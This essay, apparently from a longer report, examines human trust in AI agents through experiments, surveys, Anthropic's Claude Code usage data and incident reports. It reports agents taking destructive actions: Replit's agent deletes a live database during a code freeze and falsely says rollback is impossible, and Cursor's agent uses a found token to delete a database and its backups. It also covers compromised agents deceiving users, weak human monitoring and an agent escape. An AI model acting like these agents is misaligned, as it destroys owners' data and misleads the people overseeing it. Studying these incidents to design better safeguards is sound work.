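People can also think less of someone for using a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an experiment from 2013 in which participants judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. Colleagues might criticise an engineer for handing the checkout to an agent, and then also blame the engineer for most of any damage it causes.

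These results count against the broad claim that people judge machines more harshly. People may abandon a machine faster after a mistake and still hold the nearest human responsible for the harm. This fits the accountability explanation of trust better than the warmth explanation, since a preference for humans should have protected the human driver from blame. But the crashes were hypothetical, and both drivers were in the car. When an agent works unattended, the person who could have intervened isn't watching, and participants might shift the blame to the machine, its maker or whoever decided to leave it unattended.

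### Failing to notice a misleading agent

An owner can also trust an agent too much. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people office tasks to complete with an AI agent. The participants didn't know that an attacker had compromised the agent, so that it might rank job applicants unfairly, recommend malicious software or send out private information. They used AI often, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Before the tasks, 75.3% felt confident that they could spot problems with AI.

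Each participant received one of three warnings. Of those warned once at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual and 2.7% correctly identified what had gone wrong. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed something unusual to 20.0%. An alert that interrupted the work whenever the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25.0%, and 17.2% identified the problem. The last result is the most worrying, because the alert appeared at the right moment and most people still missed the deception.

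Knowing that a task was dangerous did little to help participants notice attacks. They rated errors in a medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on that task. People who missed the deception often reported more trust in the agent after seeing the stronger warnings, apparently because they took them as a sign of a well-run system.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The paper gives the sizes of the three groups as roughly 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also reports that 85 people, 28% of the sample, noticed an attack, which is consistent with the lower rates only if those rates are averages over several tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that technical experts are often more vulnerable than other users, but the main comparison, 6.8% against 9.6%, amounts to about five people in one group and eleven in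 the other. The broader finding, that most people missed most of the deception, doesn't depend on these details.

Jones and colleagues found that people do catch a bad adviser when they learn the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, participants followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they could not usefully judge which model deserved trust, and followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

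The owner gets this kind of feedback on the checkout after the overnight repair, but not on a data leak or a fault that appears only at the end of the month. An owner who judged the agent by the checkout alone could become more confident every week while the other damage grew.

### Language models choosing between humans and algorithms

Companies increasingly use one model to decide what another may do, so it also matters whether a model's output favors humans or algorithms. Bo and colleagues first prompted eight language models from mid-2024 to rate trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

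The models then had to bet $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm in each of six tasks. Before betting, a model saw ten past predictions from each, together with the correct answers. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better predictor would have picked each equally often. The models picked the algorithm more often than the human in every task, and in 69.9% of trials in the task where they favored it most. Most models had stated more trust in humans but then bet on algorithms, even when the algorithm had the worse record.

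When the researchers repeated the experiment with newer models in January 2026, the models rated humans and algorithms nearly equally on average. Only GPT-5 showed a clear difference, rating algorithms higher. The newer models' bets also followed the evidence much more closely. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that on a typical task where the human was the better predictor, a smaller language model tested in 2024 had about a 31% chance of betting on the human, compared with about 93% for the newer models. A small mismatch between ratings and bets remained, but in the opposite direction from before.

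If an owner asks a model whether to wake the engineer or leave the job to an agent, the answer may therefore depend on the model's generation and on how the owner asks. Giving the model the track records of both the engineer and the agent helps more than asking which it trusts. The experiment can't replace research on people, because the newer models no longer reproduce the human preference that the older ones stated.

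### Advice on one question and access to a live system

Nearly all of these experiments concern advice about a single judgement. The participant receives a recommendation, decides how to use it and keeps all the power to act. An owner who leaves an agent running overnight has given it that power, and it may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work.

Taking responsibility for a decision seems to change people's preferences. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found no significant difference between human and AI advice when people only evaluated it as bystanders. When they had to decide whether to follow the advice, they generally preferred the human's, though this preference was weaker when the decision had little to do with them. People who rate an agent as competent in a study might therefore still hesitate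 to give it their own shop's passwords.

The 2015 experiments come closer to delegation, because participants tied their pay to forecasts they could not change. But the most they could lose was a $10 bonus, and a bad forecast could not damage anything else. Nothing in the experiments corresponded to least privilege or blast radius. *Are You Sure?* used agents that could send and delete messages, but it measured whether people noticed a deception, not whether they would choose an agent over a colleague.

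Trust in a machine is also hard to separate from the quality of what it produces. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from an earlier experiment in which only the label on the advice differed, saying it came from either a human or an AI, and people changed their minds by similar amounts. That design isolates the effect of the label, but the advice labelled as human may be advice a typical human would never give. Using real human advisers avoids this problem, but a language model may argue more fluently than they do, and people may follow it for that reason.

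A closer test of the shop's decision would give owners an engineer and an agent with the same credentials and repair record. After one of them caused an expensive failure, the owners would decide which one to leave in charge the following night, with their own money at risk.

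## Surveys and usage records: how much autonomy agents are given

Surveys about handing work to AI agents have reached far more people than any experiment has, but respondents risk nothing by their answers. Companies that sell agents also keep records of what customers let the agents do. These records capture real decisions, but most of them come from programmers, and the companies decide which figures to publish.

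### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each person judged nine tasks, one drawn at random from each area, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across areas.

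For each task, people rated how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team to complete it, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). On average, they trusted the team (3.43) about as much as the human alone (3.41), and the agent alone less (3.02). Respondents knew nothing about the human worker or the agent, so the ratings reflect general expectations. The gap between human and agent could be much wider for the shop's owner, who knows the engineer.

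The main question asked people to suppose that an AI system could do the whole task, then asked "how much of the task would you want it to do?" Only 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount", and 16.0% were "none". On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for workplace tasks and 1.51 for mental health. For workplace tasks, only 11.1% of answers were "the entire amount", which is how much an engineer hands over by going to bed while an agent repairs the checkout.

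Wheeler and colleagues then estimated which factors were associated with wanting more automation, holding constant the area of life, the person's background and their other answers. Trust in the agent had the strongest link, with each extra point of trust associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. Having used AI for the same task was associated with 0.16 more points, and each point on the scale for wanting the AI to take the lead with 0.20 more. Expected savings had a small positive association, and worry that life would become less fulfilling had a small negative one. Concern about privacy had no measurable association once the model included the other answers.

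These estimates also suggest that the average gap in trust may matter little. If people trusted agents as much as human workers, a rise of 0.39 points, the model would predict only about 0.18 points more automation (0.39 × 0.47). The difference between travel and mental health is 0.89 points, almost five times as much. The calculation assumes that trust causes the wish to delegate, which a survey taken in one sitting can't establish. People who already want to hand off a chore may talk themselves into trusting an agent to do it.

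The people in this sample knew AI unusually well. All of them had used it, 54% used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive or very positive attitude towards AI. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so trust among the general public is probably lower than 3.02. Nobody in the study used a working agent, and their answers could change after one good or bad overnight run.

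Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. Another was happy for an agent to cancel subscriptions as long as it showed proof of the cancellation.

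The written answers give this conclusion moderate support. About a quarter asked the AI both to act for the person and to work alongside them, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what it did. The question didn't mention such control, so many others may have taken it for granted. The demand for proof is easier to apply to the shop, because an owner who is asleep during the repair can't approve anything but can still insist on evidence in the morning that the checkout works.

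### Choosing a machine because people seem worse

Some people may turn to AI because they think badly of the human alternatives. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations in which they needed guidance, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. For each, the students chose a chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

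The students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%, though on factual questions they chose the chatbot more often than the adult. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust", in which people transfer to AI the trust they withhold from other people.

That result is partly due to the study's design. Three of the five options were human, so a student who distrusted people would pick a machine more often even with a low opinion of machines. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model for each adviser in each situation. With only 55 students, that many models could easily produce patterns by chance.

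Still, real decisions are often forced choices of this kind. An owner whose last contractor disappeared halfway through a job needs someone to repair the checkout tonight, and might give the work to an agent without trusting it.

### What firms say

Firms have more to lose than survey respondents making hypothetical holiday bookings, and their leaders sound cautious. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the research. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes.

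Trust also seemed to be falling. CIO&Leader's *Why enterprises are slowing the march toward fully autonomous AI agents* reports a 2025 study by the consultancy Capgemini, in which 27% of organisations said they trusted fully autonomous agents, down from 43% a year earlier.

By contrast, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning*, a survey published by the consultancy Deloitte in August 2026, found that 61% of leaders surveyed expected most of the AI agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years. This is a forecast, and a manager can expect a technology to spread without wanting to give it access to the company's database today. Deloitte's definition of "generally autonomous" also kept humans in an oversight role, and 75% of the leaders thought that people working with agents created more value than automation by agents alone.

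Capgemini, Deloitte, Workato and Amazon all sell services to companies that are adopting AI. Their numbers may still be right, and it's unclear which way any bias would run, since a seller could use high trust to urge buyers to hurry or low trust to argue that they need help.

### From 75% to 56% in a month

In its 2026 surveys, the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether organisations would let an autonomous agent deploy a change to production based on automated tests, with no person checking it. This is much closer to the shop's question. VentureBeat runs these surveys itself, among readers and panel members who choose to take part.

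Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents allowed the agents to make production changes in August or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

"Trusting" overstates what the 56% had done. Only 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and they limited this to specific low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% were still working towards it. A shop that lets an agent correct a spelling mistake on its returns page without review would count among the 32%, even if the agent could never change the checkout.

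In June, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that 66% of 157 respondents from organisations with at least 100 employees allowed or were preparing to allow unreviewed changes. This figure included organisations without agents. Counted the same way, August's figure was 47% of 140 respondents, a drop of 19 points.

Most of that drop was in the share building towards allowing unreviewed changes, which fell from 33% to 20%. The share already allowing them fell from 34% to 27%. In random samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a fall of 7 points but would rarely produce one of 13. Firms may have postponed their plans for autonomy while mostly keeping their existing arrangements.

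The timing suggests that the July incidents, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, could have caused the fall, but Plumb stresses that the data don't establish a cause. Different people answered each month, and more of August's respondents had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). However, the decline also appeared within that group, from 88% to 61%.

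Another result from the same surveys makes a single cause look less likely. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt new testing software that fast, and adopting OpenAI's tools would be an odd response to an incident involving OpenAI's agents, so part of the rise probably reflects a change in who answered. That change could also explain some of the 19-point fall in the other figure.

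Firms also had reasons for caution from their own experience with AI. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI features before release said at least one feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. And the fall Capgemini reported came a year before the incidents.

Failures of this kind don't seem to make every company give agents less autonomy. In the July survey, described in VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, organisations that had suffered from a misleading test were the most likely to take people out of the process. This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a machine after seeing it fail. The simplest explanation is that companies that release many changes through agents both see more failures and have more reason to automate the checks.

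Many firms would also struggle to notice a failure. In June, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were running, using measures such as speed, cost and error messages. Just 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right. If the shop relied on the first kind of monitoring, it would not detect a checkout that charged every customer twice.

Accounts of individual companies suggest more restraint than the survey percentages do. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) found that the non-technology organisations it examined generally keep agents within clear limits. At Duke Energy, an American power company, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in a chain to help prepare credit memos, and staff are responsible for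 the final analysis. Lorica warns that most such accounts come from vendors or the companies themselves, which are unlikely to publicise unsupervised agents.

### What users let Claude Code do

The best public records of how people use agents come from Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from Claude Code and others from software that customers had built on Claude through Anthropic's public API.

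People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users pay closer attention. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it runs, and so has little need to interrupt. Once users stop approving each step, they would interrupt more even if they watched no more carefully than before.

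In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but preventing damage was not itself among the common reasons.

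The increase in auto-approval also has more than one possible explanation. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so experienced users may have had longer to find the setting that turns this off. Users who had a bad experience may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving those who were always more comfortable with the agent. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to separate growing trust from this kind of selection.

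Auto-approval also doesn't mean that users leave the agent unattended. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so in a typical session the user was probably still at the desk. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed to the increase as well as the model's ability.

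Anthropic interprets these figures as a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models could have caused both changes. METR's time horizons, which Anthropic contrasts with these figures, are the task lengths at which agents fail half the time, so people may have good reason not to leave an agent alone with such a task.

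The agent's own behaviour also limits its autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 12% requested missing credentials or access, and 11% sought approval. Stopping to ask is a useful safeguard during the day, but at two in the morning a request for a missing password would leave the checkout broken until somebody woke up. An engineer who foresees this may give the agent more passwords than it turns out to need.

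### A person in the loop, most of the time

Anthropic's API records cover thousands of customers but show only individual actions, not the sessions they belonged to. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

Both figures are less reassuring than they sound. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound, and at least a quarter of the actions probably had nobody involved. Involvement also fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes would be hardest to spot.

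A low rate per action can add up over a night. If the shop's agent took 500 actions and 0.8% were irreversible, that would be four irreversible actions. The number for a checkout repair could be much higher or lower, because the 0.8% is an average across many kinds of work, and much of the sample is long programming jobs with hundreds of small edits.

Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Deploying fixes to live web applications, which is what the shop wants, was among the riskier groups at 3.6, with a moderate autonomy score of 4.8. Monitoring system health scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. These scores suggest that people had let agents work independently mostly where little could go wrong.

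### More recent figures

Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 show large numbers of Claude Code users giving up step-by-step approval. By then, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, according to Anthropic's economic research, so anyone who still checked each step faced many prompts.

| What Claude Code users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
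| Rejected a plan that Claude proposed | 39% of plans |
| Had written a rule letting shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active users |
| Had turned off all prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with all prompts turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Nearly all the rules in the third row were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

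In the table, users rejected 3% of prompts to approve a single step but 39% of plans for the whole job. They were evidently willing to disagree with the agent when the question was worth their attention, though a plan contains more to object to, and some rejections may only have been requests for a small change. Even so, the shop's engineer could spend ten minutes reviewing the agent's plan for the repair before going to bed, instead of trying to approve each command.

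### Why people stop reading the prompts

The approval rate in Anthropic's earlier figures was about 93%, so refusals fell from about 7% to 3%. Claude may have become better at proposing sensible commands. But users had also been writing rules that let routine commands through without a prompt, so the commands that still needed approval should have been riskier on average, and careful users would have refused more of them.

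An approval rate doesn't show whether a user is careful, because it doesn't show how many of the requests were dangerous. Anthropic's study of paid testers avoids this problem by showing every tester one plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That is barely more than the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the similar rates suggest that by the end of a long session people were refusing dangerous commands hardly more often than they would refuse commands in general.

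Psychologists had described the underlying problem in factories and cockpits decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to monitor the automation, which people do badly. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills that they no longer use but will need when the machine fails. Similarly, a programmer who has approved hundreds of an agent's harmless commands has had little practice at spotting a harmful one.

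Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that automation complacency, in which people monitor a reliable machine too little to catch its failures, arises mainly when other work competes for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They attributed it to how people divide their attention, not to laziness alone. Permission prompts arrive under these conditions, because the user is usually busy with the project the agent is helping with.

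As an agent improves, dangerous requests become rarer and the user has less reason to read each one, which is a problem for anyone who relies on approvals. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and the user refuses 3% of all requests and catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Out of 20,000 requests, the user would refuse 600 but stop only one of the 20 dangerous ones. That is too little feedback for the user to learn much from.

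Real sessions seem to follow the same pattern. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that manual approval makes an agent safe.

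### Does a sandbox lead people to grant more autonomy?

If trust in agents depended on security guarantees, people with a sandbox would give their agents more freedom. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox, which seems to show that they do.

The drop in permission prompts doesn't measure users' trust in Claude. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a design that removes prompts for actions inside the sandbox's limits, so the number of prompts would have fallen just as far if every sandbox user had remained as suspicious of Claude as before.

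A real test would be to give the sandbox to a randomly chosen group of users and see whether they assign larger jobs, leave the agent alone for longer or give it more credentials than users without it. Until someone does this, the 84% shows only that a sandbox makes it practical to work without constant approvals.

A sandbox may still help people pay attention. If a session that once produced 100 prompts now produces 16, the user never reaches the point where Anthropic's testers were catching only 5% of dangerous commands. But even at the start, the testers caught only 17%, missing about five out of six. The 16 remaining prompts also matter more, because many of them are for actions outside the sandbox.

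Some people grant autonomy without any guarantee. Anthropic describes two ways users escape approval fatigue. They can set up the sandbox, which is safe but takes effort because each new ability needs configuring, or they can turn off all the prompts, which the company considers unsafe in most situations. A quarter of sessions began with the prompts off. Some of these probably ran inside a container, as Anthropic recommends for working without approvals, but the figure doesn't separate them from the rest. If most had no such protection, more people are granting autonomy because it is convenient than because it is secure.

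Gusto, which sells payroll software, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because fatigue from approval requests was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. The engineers hadn't examined the agent and decided that it deserved more freedom.

### Where words and actions part

The surveys and the usage records describe different people, so they don't show that people who say they distrust agents then give them wide autonomy. Both groups could be acting on their own views. Wheeler and colleagues asked American adults about daily life, while Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who chose the product, and many of them work on code that they can test and restore.

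VentureBeat's June survey allows a fairer comparison of opinions and plans, because the same respondents reported both. Only 5% fully trusted automated testing of agents, and half of the organisations had released an AI feature that passed its tests and then failed a customer. Yet 66% already allowed changes to production without review, based on such tests, or were preparing to. The share was slightly higher among larger organisations (70%) than smaller ones (64%).

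Firms can reasonably let a test they don't fully trust approve a low-risk change that is easy to undo, just as the shop's owner can let a new employee restock the shelves before fully trusting them. Firms also weren't relying on tests alone, and more of them expected human review (26%) than automated testing (16%) to be their fastest-growing expense on reliability. The conflict between trust and permission becomes serious if firms extend that permission from low-risk changes to systems like the checkout without becoming more confident in the tests.

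A permission prompt exists so that a person can take responsibility for a risky step. But programmers approve 97% of prompts, and most testers failed to catch dangerous commands, so an approval shows little more than that someone was present. If the shop's agent deleted real orders after such an approval, the log would still show that the engineer had authorised the deletion.

Usage records will also become harder to interpret. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen a different default. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of letting its abilities determine this automatically, and a default setting is such a choice. An engineer who opens Claude Code for the first time today gives it more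 freedom than most beginners did a year ago, without having decided to trust it.

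## Incident reports: damage done with access that had been granted

An agent with valid credentials can wreck a production system without escaping a sandbox. The public records of three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 are detailed enough to work out which limit was missing.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app on it. By SaaStr's account, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

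Nobody disputes the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). Most of the other details come from Lemkin, who posted screenshots of the conversation. The screenshots are good evidence of what the agent wrote but poor evidence of why it acted. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although the project had lasted only nine days. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, in the words people use about their own mistakes.

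The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin got the data back. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the false statement may have come from missing information. But SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's complaint that the agent had also made up reports and user data, which missing documentation can't explain. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of believing it. The shop's owner should likewise check the backups directly in the morning, whatever the agent reports about them.

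A separate test database would have prevented the loss. Lemkin had assumed that the version of the app he was experimenting with had its own database, but Replit used one database for both the test and live versions. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent kept its write access throughout.

Within 72 hours Masad announced separate test and production databases, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads its data through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the production database. Replit flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. Replit can recover a deleted production database for seven days.

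These rules would have saved Lemkin's records, but they would also stop an overnight agent from finishing any repair that changes the live database, because a person has to approve the change.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in one of the company's regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times's account, which was based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

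Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI caused it. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and Kiro requests authorisation by default.

Amazon employees told the newspaper that another of the company's AI tools had been involved in a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected the cloud business "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

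The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, arguing that any tool or manual action could have met the same access problem. That is true of the permissions, but the outage also required a decision to delete a running system, which Amazon's explanation leaves out. An engineer with the same permissions might have made the same decision, since rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a system that nobody is using. Neither side has published anything that would settle whether an engineer would have done so.

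Amazon's main remedy was mandatory peer review for access to production. A reviewer would have prevented the outage only if they had seen the plan to delete the environment and objected. Permissions that excluded deletion would have prevented the outage even if no reviewer had noticed the plan.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request that deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this caused a 30-hour outage. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers could not operate without the software.

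This case is a borderline example of granted access, because the agent found the access it used. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found a long-lived token on disk, a kind of password for programs, which was valid for the whole account. The agent used it to send a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, and Railway carried out the request as it would for any authorised program. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the API had no such delay.

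Railway recovered all the data. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway also planned to reconsider how narrowly customers can restrict a token, and to stop backups from looking unavailable on its website.

A token restricted to the agent's task would have prevented the deletion, and a backup outside the agent's reach could have shortened the outage. With the 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion as soon as somebody noticed it, though two days may not be enough if the owner is away for a long weekend. Like Cowork's no-delete setting, the delay doesn't protect against an agent writing wrong values.

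The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, blames the PocketOS team for switching off the protections that required a person to approve the agent's actions. That criticism is partly fair, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command when shown one. The lack of approval also doesn't explain why one request could destroy both the data and its backups.

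### Two accidents by people

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. On the night of 31 January 2017, its engineers were trying to repair a standby copy of the live database that had fallen behind. They needed to empty the standby server's data folder, but an engineer ran the delete command on the live server by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

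GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the engineers then found their usual backups missing or useless. The daily backup had been failing because it used software for an older version of the database. The receiving mail server had rejected the emails that should have warned the staff. Nobody had turned on another kind of backup for the database servers, because everybody assumed the existing ones were enough. GitLab restored the database from a copy that an engineer happened to have made for a test about six hours earlier. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost roughly six hours of changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

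Four weeks later, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was investigating a slow billing process in S3, a storage service that many websites depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised employee was following an established set of instructions to remove a few servers, but entered one value incorrectly and removed many more, including servers that two essential parts of S3 needed. Those parts had to be fully restarted, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for years, and the restart took longer than expected. S3 took over four hours to recover. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its outage page because that page also depended on S3.

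| Case | What happened | Disruption | Permanent loss of data | Limit that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, 2025 | Deleted the live database during a freeze | No length reported | None reported, after recovery | Separate test copy |
| Kiro at Amazon, 2025 | Deleted a live environment | 13 hours, one service in one region | None reported | Second approver or narrower permissions |
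| Cursor at PocketOS, 2026 | Deleted the database and its backups | 30 hours | None, after recovery | Narrower token, delay before deletion or separate backup |
| GitLab engineer, 2017 | Emptied the wrong server | About 18 hours | About six hours of changes | Tested backup |
| AWS employee, 2017 | Removed too many servers | Just over 4 hours, many services | None reported | Minimum capacity enforced by the tool |

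A person caused the only confirmed permanent loss in the table, though five well-known cases can't establish whether people or agents are more dangerous. In each case, a person or agent with valid access gave a command that did far more damage than anyone wanted. GitLab's engineer confused the live server with its copy, while Replit had no such copy.

Most of the missing limits also protect the shop while its owner sleeps. These are a test copy, read-only access, a delay before deletion and a backup the agent can't reach. Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person is awake.

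### Blame and repair

The two companies' reactions in 2017 are a fair test of the idea that businesses simply trust people. Neither post-mortem discusses whether the employee was careful or deserved the access. By repeatedly asking "why", GitLab traced the deletion to an undocumented repair procedure, then to a surge in load, and finally to a troll who had reported a GitLab employee's account for abuse. It traced the failed backups to the fact that nobody was responsible for testing them. GitLab's chief executive apologised personally. The engineer had volunteered their own name in a document that GitLab later made public, but the company decided to remove names in future in case other engineers minded.

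AWS didn't name its employee either. It found fault with the tool, which had let someone remove too many servers too quickly. The new version removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave part of the system below the minimum capacity it needs. This limit applies to every engineer, however experienced. AWS evidently still trusted its staff's intentions but no longer relied on them to type every number correctly.

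GitLab's case gives more support to the view that people receive special trust, because its engineers kept the ability to run dangerous commands. GitLab chose to concentrate on recovery, and on making it obvious which server an engineer was using, "instead of preventing production engineers from running certain commands". It argued that blocking one dangerous command leaves many other ways to lose data.

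That argument applies equally to an agent. But GitLab could take the engineer's behaviour after the mistake for granted. The engineer stopped the command, and the team asked colleagues for help and broadcast the recovery live on YouTube. Increment reports that GitLab then changed its procedures to broadcast every serious outage. Lemkin, by contrast, had to recover his data while the agent told him it was gone.

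In the agent cases, people and companies blamed one another. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the AI industry, while The Daily WTF blamed Crane's team. Amazon criticised its own tool after an employee's wrong input in 2017, but it blamed the Kiro outage on user error. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to protect the product's reputation. The two responses were still partly alike, because badly set permissions are also a system fault, and Amazon changed its system both times.

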